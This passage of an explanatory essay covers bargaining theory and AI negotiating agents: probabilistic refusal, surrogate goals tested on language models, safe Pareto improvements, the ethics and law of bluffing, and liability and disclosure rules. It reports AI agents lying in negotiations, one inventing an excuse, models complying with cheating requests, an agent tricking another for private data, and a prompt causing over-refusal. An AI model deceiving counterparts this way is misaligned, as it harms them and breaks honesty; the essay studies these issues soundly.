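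In the replies, Stuart Armstrong suggested giving each side what the other considers its fair share. If you think $100 should be split equally, and your counterpart thinks she deserves $60, you get $40, she gets $50 and nobody gets the remaining $10. Neither of you can increase your own share by changing your idea of fairness, because that idea determines only what the other receives. In the asymmetric game, this would give the players 2 and 1, the same limit that Stastny and colleagues later derived.

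But exaggeration carries no penalty either. Someone who claims to deserve 60 still gets 50 from people who believe in an equal split, and gets 60 from the rare person who will settle for 40. Even one such person in a thousand makes the exaggerated claim worthwhile. When two people who both claim 60 meet, each gets 40 and they waste 20. Yudkowsky argued that anyone who makes an unfair demand must therefore lose something by it, so that a few exploitable agents don't give everybody else a reason to demand more.

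### Refusing one time in five

With a fixed sum of money, every dollar you give up goes to the other side, so you can't make a smaller deal as the factory did. But you can accept an offer with some probability instead of always accepting or rejecting it. Yudkowsky described this method in a work of fiction. *Probabilistic Negotiation* quotes that work, and *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* (2024) extends the method to other games.

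Suppose you think 50 of the 100 dollars is fair, and the proposer offers you 40 and keeps 60. Her expected payoff should be less than the 50 dollars she would get from an equal split, so your probability of accepting must be below 50/60, or about 0.83. The table compares an acceptance probability of 0.8 with some alternatives.

| Your response to an offer of 40 | Proposer expects | You expect |
|---|---|---|
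| Always accept | 60 | 40 |
| Accept with probability 0.8 | 48 | 32 |
| Accept with probability 0.4 | 24 | 16 |
| Always refuse | 0 | 0 |

A reader of *How to give in to threats* proposed accepting with a probability equal to the share offered, here 0.4. That also deters unfair offers, but it wastes far more because you reject the offer 60% of the time instead of 20%. If the proposer will not go above 40, accepting with a probability of 0.8 still gets you, on average, 80% of what you would get by always accepting.

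Asking for too much costs a proposer only two dollars on average against a responder who accepts $40 with a probability of 0.8. If a proportion *e* of responders always accept $40 and the rest accept it with that probability, a proposer gains from the low offer when 10*e* > 2(1 − *e*), which means *e* > 1/6. If more than a sixth of responders always accept, the others would need to refuse more often to deter low offers.

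The rule is expensive when both sides are sincere. If the proposer really believes she deserves $60, you still refuse one time in five, and together you lose an average of $20. She could use the same rule against you. Since she considers $40 your fair share, she would have to accept your offer of an equal split less than 80 per cent of the time. The waste grows with the disagreement. If she thought she deserved $80, you would have to refuse more than three offers in eight, and you would average less than $12.50. Changing your idea of fairness after repeated refusals would save some of these deals, but it would also encourage people to pretend they believe they deserve more.

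Haggling creates another difficulty because talks can continue after a refusal. Suppose the proposer first offers you 10 and keeps 90. The rule lets you accept about half the time. If she offers an equal split whenever you refuse, she averages about 70, which is more than the 50 she would get from an equal split. *How to give in to threats* suggests refusing all the early offers and randomizing only your response to the final one. But it is often unclear which offer is final, and a bargainer may improve her offer for an honest reason, such as learning that her fallback option is worse than she thought.

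*Probabilistic Negotiation* reports one real use of the method. Before a pay review, an employee at a financial firm told their boss that they would be 100 per cent likely to stay if they got the highest rating, 90 per cent if they got an average one, 70 per cent if they got a below-average one and 50 per cent if they got a formal warning about performance. The rating was average. The employee rolled a ten-sided die without the boss seeing, and the result was to stay. This may have worked because the employee ran a risk analytics team, and a reader warned that it would look like a nasty game in other workplaces. A negotiating agent could publish its probabilities and use a random draw that the other side can check, but a person who lost a deal that way would be no less annoyed.

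### Bargainers who never give way

Deterrence works only on counterparts who respond to it. The entry *Ultimatum Game* describes a car buyer who credibly refuses to pay more than $5,300, a price that gives the seller a tenth of the surplus. The seller can only accept that price or walk away, however long they talk.

Economists call such bargainers obstinate types. In a 1991 textbook, Roger Myerson showed that even a small chance of meeting an obstinate type can matter a great deal, because ordinary bargainers profit by imitating such types. Abreu and Gul's reputation model allows obstinate types on both sides.

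Suppose that obstinate sellers insist on 60 dollars for the bicycle and obstinate students insist on 50. Whoever gives way gains 10 dollars and the other gains 20. Each day of delay reduces the value of a deal by 10 per cent. An ordinary student who could gain 10 dollars by giving way now therefore loses about a dollar by waiting a day, but he gains 10 more if the seller gives way first. He is just willing to wait if there is a 10 per cent chance each day that she will. The same is true for an ordinary seller. Neither can safely propose 55, because this would reveal that they are not obstinate, and in the model a bargainer known to be ordinary soon has to give way completely.

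If just 1 per cent of people on each side are obstinate, a stand-off between two bargainers who are willing to compromise can last up to 46 days. Each expects to gain only 10 dollars, so delay wastes about a third of the surplus.

Now suppose that 4 per cent of students are obstinate, but still only 1 per cent of sellers. A seller who holds out has more reason to fear that the student will never move. In the model, three quarters of sellers give way at once. Of the sellers who remain, 4 per cent are obstinate, so the two sides are evenly matched. Ordinary students now expect $17.50, while ordinary sellers still expect $10. If no sellers were obstinate, they would all give way almost immediately.

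A few inflexible agents could therefore change how everyone bargains. They could be far fewer than the committed minorities that replaced established names in the experiments on conventions, and they wouldn't need to convert anyone. If a firm made 4 per cent of its purchasing agents obstinate, the rest would get better prices as long as suppliers couldn't tell which agents were obstinate. This result depends on strong assumptions, including that everyone knows how common obstinacy is and calculates correctly. Real sellers might walk away or take offence.

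*How to give in to threats* recommends treating a rigid counterpart like any other, and accepting the offer of 40 with the same probability whether it comes from a person or from a stone with a demand written on it. If negotiators accepted the offer more often from a stone, people would have a reason to send stones in their place.

But the other side may commit itself before it knows how you will respond. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, raises this objection in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026). Two AI systems, each with good reason to expect the other to yield, might each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of something before either can check what the other has done. A policy that would have deterred the demand is then useless.

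### Threats and harmless targets

Even refusing an unfair offer can look like a threat. A post from July 2026, *Isn't it a threat to reject unfair offers in the ultimatum game*, asks why a responder who says "less than five and we both get nothing" is not making one. The responder promises to harm both players to change the proposer's plan. One reply is that a threat uses a consequence that the wider culture considers illegitimate, or tries to get more than a fair share. This distinction is sensible, but it assumes that the two sides agree about what is fair, and they don't. Yudkowsky's rule has the same gap, because he assumed that a method for finding the fair point was already available.

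Surrogate goals offer protection against threats without anyone having to decide whose view of fairness is right. A surrogate goal is a harmless extra goal given to an agent so that others aim threats at it instead of at what the principal values. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a blog post the following year.

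Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, give the example of David, who owns a restaurant. A fraudulent company threatens to pay to spread damaging rumours about him unless he buys a place in its business directory. David can tell his agent to treat the company burning that money as just as bad as the company spending it on rumours. The company can then threaten to burn the money instead.

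Suppose the listing costs $500, the rumours would cost David $2,000, and either threat would cost the company $100 to carry out. David's agent gives in 40 per cent of the time, and the company always carries out its threat if the agent refuses.

| Threat | Company expects | David expects to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Spread rumours | $140 | $1,400 |
| Burn money | $140 | $200 |

The company does equally well either way, so it has no reason to resist the change. If the agent cared less about burned money than about rumours, the company would go back to rumours. If it cared more, David would pay for the listing more often. David could also make the agent slightly less likely to yield to rumours, which would give the company a positive reason to switch. All of this requires the company to believe that the agent has the surrogate goal.

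Oesterheld and colleagues tested four ways of giving a language model this goal. The simplest was a prompt explaining surrogate goals. The second was fine-tuning, meaning further training on examples of the desired responses. The third used three separate prompts to check whether a message contained a surrogate threat, translate any such threat into an ordinary one, and generate a response to the translation. The last prompt therefore contained no mention of surrogate goals or burned money. The fourth was the same as the third, except that the researchers fine-tuned the model that did the translating.

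They wrote 101 scenarios like David's with GPT-4's help. Each had an ordinary threat, an equally costly threat to burn money, and a pointless threat, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas. They sampled 20 responses to measure how often a model gave in to each threat. The models needed detailed instructions even before the experiment began, because some never gave in to any threat, while others gave in to pointless threats about as often as to real ones.

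Fine-tuning brought responses to the two kinds of costly threat closest together. The three-prompt method did almost as well, and the simple prompt did much worse. The three-prompt method also had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 scenarios where money might burn but nobody made a threat, it changed the models' choices by about 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model. Fine-tuning changed them by about 9 points, and the simple prompt changed them by a little over 5 if the model reasoned first and by more than 10 if it did not. The simple prompt also made Claude 3 Opus noticeably worse at unrelated tests, mostly because the model refused more questions.

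These models date from 2023 and 2024, and their successors may be better at following a simple prompt. The more serious limitation is that no opponent made the threats. The experiment showed that an agent can respond to two threats in the same way, but not that a blackmailer would notice this, believe it and choose the harmless threat. The agents could also only give in or refuse. A real agent could respond to the rumours with advertising, and it is unclear what the equivalent response to burned money would be.

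### Making disagreement less costly

Surrogate goals belong to a wider class of proposals called safe Pareto improvements. These are changes to how parties bargain that leave each of them at least as well off, however they would otherwise have bargained. The parties can therefore accept such a change without agreeing on what is fair or who would have won.

One version is renegotiation, which Anthony DiGiovanni, Jesse Clifton and Nicolas Macé develop in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024). Each agent keeps its original strategy but adds a conditional clause. If the counterpart has a similar clause and their demands turn out to be incompatible, both agents switch to an outcome they both prefer. In the bicycle sale, where the seller's agent insists on 60 dollars and the student's on 50, such clauses could guarantee each side the 10 dollars it would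 have gained by giving way.

However, this makes insisting safer. An agent that insists now gains 20 dollars if the other agent gives way and at least 10 otherwise, so it has no reason to give way and may demand even more. The CLR agenda notes this danger and says counterparts can be expected to take part only if doing so does not encourage higher demands. How they could make sure of that is an open question.

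Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, address disagreement about fairness by improving every outcome in proportion. In their example, two players can each insist or give way, and both suffer badly if both insist. Player 2 can also surrender completely, which gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 nothing. Player 2 would never choose this alone, but it gives the largest total payoff. The players agree to write their moves on slips of paper first, and commit to a particular combination of real moves and payments for each result of the written moves.

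| What they write | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both insist | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Only player 1 insists | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only player 2 insists | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both give way | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

If only player 1 writes "insist", for example, player 2 surrenders and player 1 pays back 3 of the 8. Every payoff under the agreement is half the original plus 2.5. This halves both the gain from insisting and the loss from a clash, so the players have no new reason to be aggressive. With or without the agreement, insisting is worthwhile only if the chance that the other player insists is below one in six. A player who was sure of winning the original game would lose nothing by signing this agreement, but would reject an agreement to toss a coin.

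The method needs an outcome with a larger total for the players to share. If there is none, Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest that the players sell an outside investor the right to a payment if they clash. In the same game without the option to surrender, the players agree that if both write "insist", they will choose a peaceful outcome worth 6 in total and pay the investor 24. Each still ends up with −9, so the deterrent remains, but the investor receives money that would otherwise be destroyed. If the chance of a clash is 1 in 36, the investor would pay up to two thirds of a unit in advance, which the players keep.

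In tests on randomly generated games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that allowing payments made safe improvements possible much more often than earlier methods did. But payments also made it harder to choose among these improvements, because the players could divide the benefits in many ways. Two agents could disagree about which division is fair, just as they might have disagreed about the price. If they can't agree on a division, though, they can still play the original game.

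The CLR agenda argues that surrogate goals may work only if an agent adopts them before it makes other bargaining commitments. An agent that already has the surrogate goal when it sets its demands treats a threat to burn money as a threat of real loss, so it has a reason to keep its demands moderate. But if the principal sets the demands first, knowing that the agent will later deflect any threats, he can ask for as much as he likes without fearing that those threats will be carried out against him.

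## What does a negotiating agent owe the other side?

The student's agent has offered 50 dollars for the used bicycle and is authorized to go to 70. The seller asks, "Is that your best price?" Many people in the agent's place would say yes without thinking of it as a lie. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether it is one, and lawyers have working rules for such cases, but neither group had software in mind.

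### The poker defence

Albert Carr gave the best-known defence of bluffing in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1968. In passages collected in *Albert Carr on Business Ethics*, he wrote that the "ethics of business are game ethics, different from the ethics of religion." Carr compared business to poker, where nobody expects players to follow what churches preach and a player who bluffs a friend out of a good hand has done nothing wrong. On this view, bluffing in business is acceptable because everyone involved has chosen to play the game.

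*Albert Carr “Is Business Bluffing Ethical?”*, a philosopher's outline of the essay, separates this moral claim from Carr's factual ones. Carr believed that ordinary business practice breaks the rules of private morality, that most business people accept this, and that they need such practices to survive or succeed. The outline notes that surviving and succeeding are very different. Even if most business people accept bluffing, the other negotiator may not.

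Critics have focused on that gap. Sherwood, in *A Lie Is a Lie*, rejects the argument from consent along with four other defences of lying in negotiations. If a car salesman and his customer both understood that anything he said about the air conditioning might be false, she would have no reason to ask about it. People do ask about best prices, so they presumably haven't agreed that the answers may be lies. This argument goes a little too far, because someone who knows that one answer in ten is false can still learn a lot from the answers. But Sherwood is still right on the simpler point that many people never agreed to the practice.

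Carr's defence is weaker still when one of the negotiators is an AI agent. A bluff deceives nobody only if the listener knows how much to discount it. In the business-school exercises run by Zhu and colleagues, a judge caught some models lying far more often than others. A seller who doesn't know which model she is dealing with, or what its principal told it, cannot know how far to trust it. The agent may not know what rules she follows either. A developer could publish its agent's policy on bluffing, which most human negotiators don't do. Carr's argument would then largely hold for a firm whose purchasing department reads such policies, but not for someone who sells a bicycle once in ten years.

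### Who takes the risk?

Strudler (2023), in *Lying about Reservation Prices in Business Negotiation*, agrees that consent cannot justify bluffing but defends some of it on the ground that the person bluffed has assumed the risk. In one of his examples, Puritanical Paolo tells the other players at a poker game that lying is wrong and that they must not lie to him. They laugh, and he joins the game anyway. Paolo has not consented to being bluffed, but he can hardly complain when it happens, because he has assumed the risk. For Strudler, a person assumes a risk if she knowingly and voluntarily exposes herself to it and it is fair to leave her with it.

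Strudler thinks lies about reservation prices often meet both conditions. Each side needs a rough idea of the other's limit, but whoever reveals a limit first may be at a disadvantage, so mutual bluffing protects both sides while they gradually learn each other's limits. Strudler makes exceptions for lies to naive counterparts, who don't know what they are exposed to, and for lies about the goods, which can make a fair deal impossible.

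Strudler's main illustration is a taxi driver in Madrid who said that Strudler's ten boxes were far too many for the car. Strudler believed him and said he would find another way. When the driver replied that it was hopeless to reason with him, Strudler realised that the claim had been an invitation to bargain, but he was too perplexed to continue. The driver left cursing, and Strudler rented a car. Strudler thinks the lie conveyed real information, that the ride would be expensive. Sherwood (2025), in *An Unreasonable Assumption*, draws the opposite lesson because the lie destroyed a deal that both men wanted. Sherwood also notes that the driver lied about the capacity of his car, not about his price. One kind of lie easily leads to the other: "I won't pay more than £10,000" becomes "I can't pay more", and then "I only have £10,000".

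Sherwood's most damaging objection is that people often don't bargain "voluntarily". Nobody has to play poker, but people need homes and jobs, and often cars, and many would avoid haggling over them if they could. Sherwood concedes that a tourist bazaar might qualify, because visitors know what to expect and can do without a souvenir. A job applicant who must negotiate pay with a company's agent knows much less about what to expect and can't walk away as easily.

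In *Deception and Mutual Trust*, an older reply to Strudler, Dees and Cramton (1995) use a lower standard for criticizing a practice. They call it morally regrettable if the world would be better with less of it. They count deception about reservation prices as regrettable even where it is hard to prevent or punish, and worry that defending it removes the pressure to find a better alternative.

Strudler's fairness condition may count against agents that lie. He discusses Ida, a factory worker who disables an easily defeated safety device and is injured. She knew the danger, but Strudler thinks it reasonable for courts to hold the manufacturer responsible, because it could have made a better device. Asking all human hagglers to stop bluffing is asking a lot, because they have habits, nerves and pride. A developer can much more easily train or instruct an agent not to lie, even if the result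 is imperfect. If an honest answer protects the principal about as well, it is hard to see why the seller should bear the risk of a dishonest one.

### Four answers to one question

The agent can tell the seller the truth, refuse to answer, evade the question or lie. The truth, "No, I can pay 70," gives away the student's whole position. A bare "no" reveals less, but still gives her a reason to hold out for more.

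A refusal can be just as revealing. Suppose the seller would accept 40 dollars, and three in ten buyers who offer 50 could go to 70, while the others can go no higher. If she accepts 50, she gains 10. If she holds out for 65, she gains 25 if the buyer can pay more and loses the sale if he can't. So holding out is worthwhile only if she thinks the chance that he can pay more is above 40 per cent (10/25). The table shows what the student, whose limit is 70, would pay under different policies.

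| The agent's policy | What the seller learns about the student | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Always tells the truth | His limit is 70 | 65 |
| Confirms a true limit, otherwise refuses to answer | He has room | 65 |
| Always refuses to answer | Nothing | 50 |
| Always says yes | Nothing, if she knows the policy | 50 |

An agent that refuses to answer only when it has something to hide reveals that it is hiding something. Always refusing protects the student as well as lying does, at least against a seller who knows that buyers always say yes. Sherwood similarly advises people never to discuss "best" or "final" offers, even when it would help. He admits that this takes discipline, which should be easier to build into software than to expect from a tired human buyer.

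Lying does better in some cases. If six in ten buyers had room to pay more, a seller who learned nothing would hold out for 65 dollars, while one who believed the agent's "yes" would accept 50. The lie saves the student 15 dollars, but only because the seller is trusting, and Strudler excludes such naive counterparts. A lie can also work on a shrewd seller if enough other buyers are honest, in which case the liar profits from their honesty. If two thirds of the buyers with room admitted it, only a third of those who said yes would be lying, and the seller would be right to accept 50.

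Consistent refusal also hurts a buyer whose limit really is 50, because he loses the deal when the seller holds out and his agent won't confirm the limit. Allowing agents to lie wouldn't help him, since the seller couldn't tell his honest "yes" from a false one. To convince the seller, he would need proof or a pattern of shrinking concessions.

Evasion falls between refusal and deceit. "That's a fair price for a bicycle with a worn chain" is an opinion about the bicycle, and the seller can see that it doesn't answer her question. "I'm on a strict budget" is literally true, because the mandate caps the price at 70, but the agent would say it to make her think the budget is 50. Someone who objects to lying because it creates a false belief should object to this too. Saying "I don't discuss limits, but I can offer 50 today" avoids the problem.

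### What lawyers may say

Lawyers are the nearest existing model for a representative who must be loyal to one side and still owes something to the other. Most states base their rules for lawyers on the American Bar Association's model rules. Washington Courts' *RPC 4.1 Truthfulness in Statements to Others* prohibits a lawyer acting for a client from knowingly making a false statement of material fact or law to anyone else. The lawyer must also disclose a material fact if that is necessary to avoid assisting a client's crime or fraud, unless the duty of confidentiality forbids it. Otherwise, lawyers generally have no duty to tell the other side anything useful.

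The official commentary narrows what counts as a fact. Kansas Courts' *Transactions with Persons other than Clients* reproduces the passage, which relies on "generally accepted conventions in negotiation". Under those conventions, people ordinarily don't take estimates of price or value, or a party's intentions about an acceptable settlement, as statements of material fact. The rule therefore depends partly on bargaining customs. If agents changed those customs, they could change what lawyers may say without anyone amending the rule.

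The ABA's ethics committee distinguished puffing from false statements of fact in its Formal Opinion 06-439 of April 2006. According to ABA Journal's *Rules Of The Game*, a lawyer may downplay a client's willingness to compromise or exaggerate the strength of a case. The committee calls this posturing or puffing, and thinks the other side would not be justified in relying on it. But a lawyer for an employer may not tell a union that a benefit would cost $100 per employee when it would cost only $20, and a lawyer negotiating for an injured plaintiff may not conceal that the client has died. Lawyers must also take care not to phrase a bargaining position as a false statement of fact.

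*Misrepresenting the Client's "Bottom Line"*, from the legal training provider PLI, explains that a lawyer selling a licence may not misstate the size or existence of another bidder's offer, and that doing so could make both lawyer and client liable for fraud. Yet ABA Journal opens its account with the owner of an old car who claims to have a higher offer, and calls such embellishment an expected part of horse trading in most circumstances. Lawyers thus face a stricter standard than many people apply to themselves, so an agent modelled on a lawyer would have to refuse to tell some lies that its principal might tell without much guilt.

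A 2015 California ethics opinion applied the same framework, according to a summary by Ezel, a legal-technology company. The opinion allowed an overstated bottom line but not an invented eyewitness, an inflated wage figure, a false insurance limit or a threat of bankruptcy by someone who knew he was ineligible for it.

The parties cannot agree to drop the rule either. Ezel's *ABA Formal Opinion 06-439* quotes the committee as saying that people whom Rule 4.1 protects "are not permitted to waive that protection", and reports that the committee rejected the idea that agreeing to mediation implies consent to deception. Carr's argument therefore cannot apply to material facts.

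The permission to bluff about limits is not entirely secure. *Negotiation Ethics for Real World Interactions (Part II)* stresses the word "ordinarily" in the commentary and argues that the ABA committee has treated a client's actual bottom line as material. Minnesota's version, *Rule 4.1 Truthfulness in Statements to Others* (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes), omits "material" and forbids any knowingly false statement of fact or law.

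This uncertainty matters more for software than for people. A human buyer's limit is often a vague intention that changes as talks go on, so "I wouldn't go above 50" is hard to call false. An agent's limit may be a number in a written mandate. In that case, "My instructions stop at 50" can be checked against the document, and it seems much closer to the false cost figure than to puffing. On the ordinary reading of Rule 4.1, a lawyer could say that the student would be reluctant to go higher, but would be unwise to misquote the student's instructions.

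The comparison with lawyers has limits. The rule forbids what a lawyer does "knowingly", and it is unclear how that word applies to a model that makes up a detail, as one did in Project Deal when it blamed a slow reply on moving house. A lawyer can also lose her licence and livelihood, which gives her a personal reason to disobey a dishonest client. In the experiments by Köbis and colleagues, human agents often refused requests to cheat, while language models mostly complied. Lawyers also often negotiate with other lawyers, who know what puffing is.

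### Anthropic's questions for law firms

AI developers are now looking at the same model. The *Financial Times*, citing people familiar with Anthropic's thinking, reported in October 2026 that the company was consulting law firms about how lawyers pursue a client's interests while respecting a fair outcome. Anthropic declined to comment. According to 凤凰网, the company is studying "negotiation norms" for AI models that deal with one another on behalf of people whose goals conflict. The uses under consideration include haggling over prices, settling customer-service disputes and asking for better pay.

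A negotiating agent has to decide how far to distrust its counterpart. Anthropic reportedly wants agents to be sceptical without becoming paranoid. Some suspicion is necessary, because in Vaccaro's competition one agent tried to trick another into revealing private information. But an agent that treats every claim as a lie will insult honest people and lose deals.

Suppose the bicycle's seller says somebody else has offered 61 dollars. If the student's agent pays 62, he gains 8 for certain. Insisting on 55 gains him 15 if she is lying and nothing if she isn't. Paying is better if the chance that she is telling the truth is above 7/15, or about 47 per cent. How suspicious the agent should be therefore depends on how honest sellers usually are, and on whether she can easily show it the other offer. The agent can ask to see the offer without accusing her of anything.

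Anthropic is also considering how often an agent should check with its user during a negotiation. Frequent checks would catch mistakes and let the user veto dubious tactics, but they would use up time that delegation is supposed to save. A third idea is for the user to sign a document confirming the agent's task and the rules it must follow. Colliander (2026), in *AI ska förhandla din lön*, a Swedish account of the same report, compares this to a power of attorney. A signed document would make it harder for the user to deny having authorised a lie, but it would do less for the counterpart, who may never see it.

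Colliander's details of Project Swap, Anthropic's book-trading experiment, suggest that an agent can consider the other side's interests and lose little by it. Agents traded on behalf of 201 employees. The company told half of the agents to be ruthless and the other half to make sure that everyone got a book they liked. The ruthless agents did better by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Moving from the company's cheapest model to Opus gained about six times as much. However, the stakes were low, since colleagues were trading free books.

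The Project Swap researchers also used stockbrokers and advisers as models, in addition to lawyers. An American stockbroker must seek the best available price for a client, and both brokers and advisers must pass licensing exams. The researchers suggest that agents may need a similar certificate, plus a test of whether they have understood the client. These safeguards mainly protect the client. To protect the seller, a certificate would also have to test what the agent says when lying would help its client.

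Developers have already published some general rules. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, released in January 2026, says that Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it interacts with. This includes white lies and false impressions built from true statements, so it rules out both "yes" and the remark about a strict budget, though Claude may decline to answer. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, covered the other party to a negotiation less clearly, because they stated their default rule against lying in terms of not misleading the user.

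Anthropic's rule is stricter than the ordinary reading of Rule 4.1, and close to Sherwood's position. But a written rule doesn't guarantee the behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released before the constitution, had a lie rate of nearly 32 per cent in the negotiations Zhu and colleagues studied.

### Is the deal binding?

American contract law already covers agreements made by electronic agents. In that area, Anthropic's report on Project Deal went too far in concluding that policy and legal frameworks for models that transact on people's behalf "simply don't exist yet", a line that Legal IT Insider used in the title of *Anthropic’s AI agent-to-agent marketplace experiment*. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every state except New York has adopted, electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew of their actions or reviewed the terms. Under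 the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, courts may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, provided the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. If the student's agent agrees to pay 55 dollars for a bicycle, the student is very probably bound by that agreement.

The difficulty is deciding which of an agent's actions are attributable to the principal. Legal IT Insider asks whether someone who gave only general instructions has authorised a particular deal, and what happens when an agent exceeds its mandate. Its example is the Project Deal agent that bought a man a snowboard identical to one he already owned. That agent seems to have followed its instructions but chosen badly, and the principal is normally responsible for such a mistake.

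A harder case would be an agent that paid $75 when it was authorized to pay at most $70. When a human representative exceeds a limit like this, courts ask whether the principal gave the other side reason to believe that the representative had authority. A seller who cannot see the limit would often have such a reason. Courts may reason similarly about software, although American agency law has traditionally treated a program as its user's tool rather than a legal agent.

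The 1999 act also gives people some protection when they deal with machines. If the seller types $6 instead of $60 and the buyer's agent gives her no chance to prevent or correct the error, she can undo the deal, provided she reports the mistake promptly and has not benefited from it. The buyer therefore has a practical reason to have the agent confirm a price that looks like a mistake, even when the mistake is in the buyer's favor.

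Agents may also have trouble establishing what terms they agreed to. In *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?*, Bridget McCormack, head of the American Arbitration Association, argues that the click-through terms of online shopping may not carry over to deals between agents. The association is developing an open standard called Legal Context Protocol with Integra Ledger, a blockchain company. The protocol would put the legal terms at a known location where agents can find and verify them, and attach a digital fingerprint of the terms to the payment. If a dispute arose, both sides could show which terms applied. The association, whose business is resolving disputes, says the protocol would not solve problems of authority or model mistakes.

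### Who answers for a lie?

Suppose the student's agent falsely tells the seller that a shop has offered him the same bicycle for 45 dollars, and she drops her price. If he told the agent to say so, it is his lie, just as if he had written it in a letter. If he only told it to get the bicycle as cheaply as possible, fraud is harder to prove, because it generally requires that someone knew the statement was false or was reckless about it. But the seller may be able to cancel the sale and get the bicycle back without proving fraud. American contract law often allows a party to cancel a deal that a material false statement led her to make, even if nobody intended to deceive her.

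In 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because its chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and ordered the airline to compensate him. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the chatbot was answering questions rather than bargaining. Still, it is hard to see why a firm should be liable for its chatbot's mistakes but not for deliberately false statements by its AI negotiator.

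How much of the blame belongs to the developer is much less settled. Legal IT Insider lists three candidates for blame: the organisation that deploys the agent, the company that provides the AI and the individual who wrote the instructions. It also raises the possibility that a malicious message from the other side caused the loss. The case for holding the developer responsible is strongest when the agent tells a lie that nobody asked for, since the principal may have had no way to foresee it. Few sellers would sue over ten dollars, but a lying agent may cause thousands of such small losses, which regulators are better placed to pursue than the victims.

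### Saying that it is a machine

European law now requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious from the circumstances. This duty is in the first paragraph of Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*. Article 50 began to apply on that date, as Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules* (2026) explains. The EU's later amendments postponed only some duties. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) reports that generative systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output as artificial, so that grace period has also ended. Infringements can bring fines of up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business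 federation.

The disclosure duty in Article 50 of the EU AI Act is narrow when applied to bargaining. A French seller should learn that the buyer's messages come from a machine, but the article does not entitle her to know which model it is, what its principal told it or whether it is bluffing. The duty also seems not to apply when her own agent handles all the communication, because it concerns direct contact with people.

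Disclosing an AI agent puts the principal at a disadvantage, since Dvorak and colleagues found that people were less fair to someone they knew was represented by ChatGPT. Principals therefore have a selfish reason to hide the agent, which is a good argument for making disclosure compulsory.

### May a business turn an agent away?

The other side has obligations too. A customer might send an honest, clearly labelled agent and find that the shop won't talk to it, or quotes it a higher price. Kern asked Zach Shefska about this. His company, CarEdge, sells agents that negotiate with car dealers, and he compares them to the estate agents and attorneys people already use. He argues that a dealer who would give a human shopper a written price should need a compelling operational or security reason to withhold it from that shopper's agent.

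Even Shefska doesn't think the law should force every business to negotiate with every agent. He accepts that a dealer may check that an agent is authentic and authorised, protect customer data and set rules for transactions. He expects dealers to accept agents mainly because of competition, since customers who use agents won't find the dealers who refuse them. His company, CarEdge, is also building software for dealers that would give shoppers' agents direct access to dealers' stock and prices. His forecast could be correct, but he stands to profit from both shoppers and dealers if it is.

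Businesses can point out that American sellers are generally free to choose their customers and prices, apart from specific prohibitions such as those on racial discrimination. When Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over an agent that shopped on its site, it argued that such agents should identify themselves and respect a business's decision not to take part. Perplexity called the legal threat bullying. Both companies offer AI shopping tools, so both had a commercial interest in the dispute.

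Agents can also impose costs on the other side. Suppose a written quote takes $10 of a salesperson's time, and every customer buys from one of the dealers who quoted. If each customer asks three dealers, the quotes cost dealers a total of $30 per car sold. If each customer's agent asks twenty, they cost $200. A dealer could then fairly charge for quotes or limit them. But if the dealer's own software produces quotes for a few cents, cost no longer justifies these restrictions, and the dealer's only remaining reason for them is to deal with customers who compare fewer prices.

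Charging agents a higher price is harder to defend than checking their credentials, at least when serving them costs no more. Some people use an agent because they don't speak the dealer's language well or because a disability makes haggling difficult, and they would have to pay the surcharge. A shop that doesn't want to haggle with software can avoid this by charging everyone the same fixed price. A dealer has a much weaker case for refusing to hear from customers' agents if it bargains through an agent of its own.

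## How should an agent be instructed and limited before it negotiates?

Suppose a tenant's lease is about to end. She pays 1,500 dollars a month to a landlord who owns two flats and looks after them himself, and she would pay up to 1,600 to stay another year. Her dishwasher is broken, and she wants to stay on good terms with him because she will need his help again. If she sends an agent to negotiate the renewal, she has to decide what to tell it, what it may tell the landlord and when it must consult her.

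### Finding out what the tenant wants

An agent negotiating a lease for a tenant cannot trade slightly higher rent for a working dishwasher if it knows only about the rent. Before it starts, it should ask her how much more she would pay if the landlord fixed the dishwasher. If she says 40 dollars a month, and her limit without the repair is 1,560 dollars, then her limit with it is 1,600. If the repair costs the landlord 300 dollars, or 25 dollars a month over a one-year lease, both can gain from including it.

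People often overlook terms other than price. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026), pairs of people negotiated the sale of a web domain. Of the 83 pairs who bargained without help, only 8 wrote anything besides the price into their agreement. A language model interviewed other participants about what else they might want. Public recognition or promotion came up in 109 of 152 interviews, but only 29 people clearly wanted it. An interviewer that suggests terms therefore has to check that the person cares about them.

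People's preferences also change during a negotiation. Yang and Nyarko think this helps explain why older software, which relied on preferences stated beforehand, rarely improved on people's own deals. Interviewing people takes little effort, but a short interview misses a lot, as the agents' mistaken rankings in Anthropic's book swap showed.

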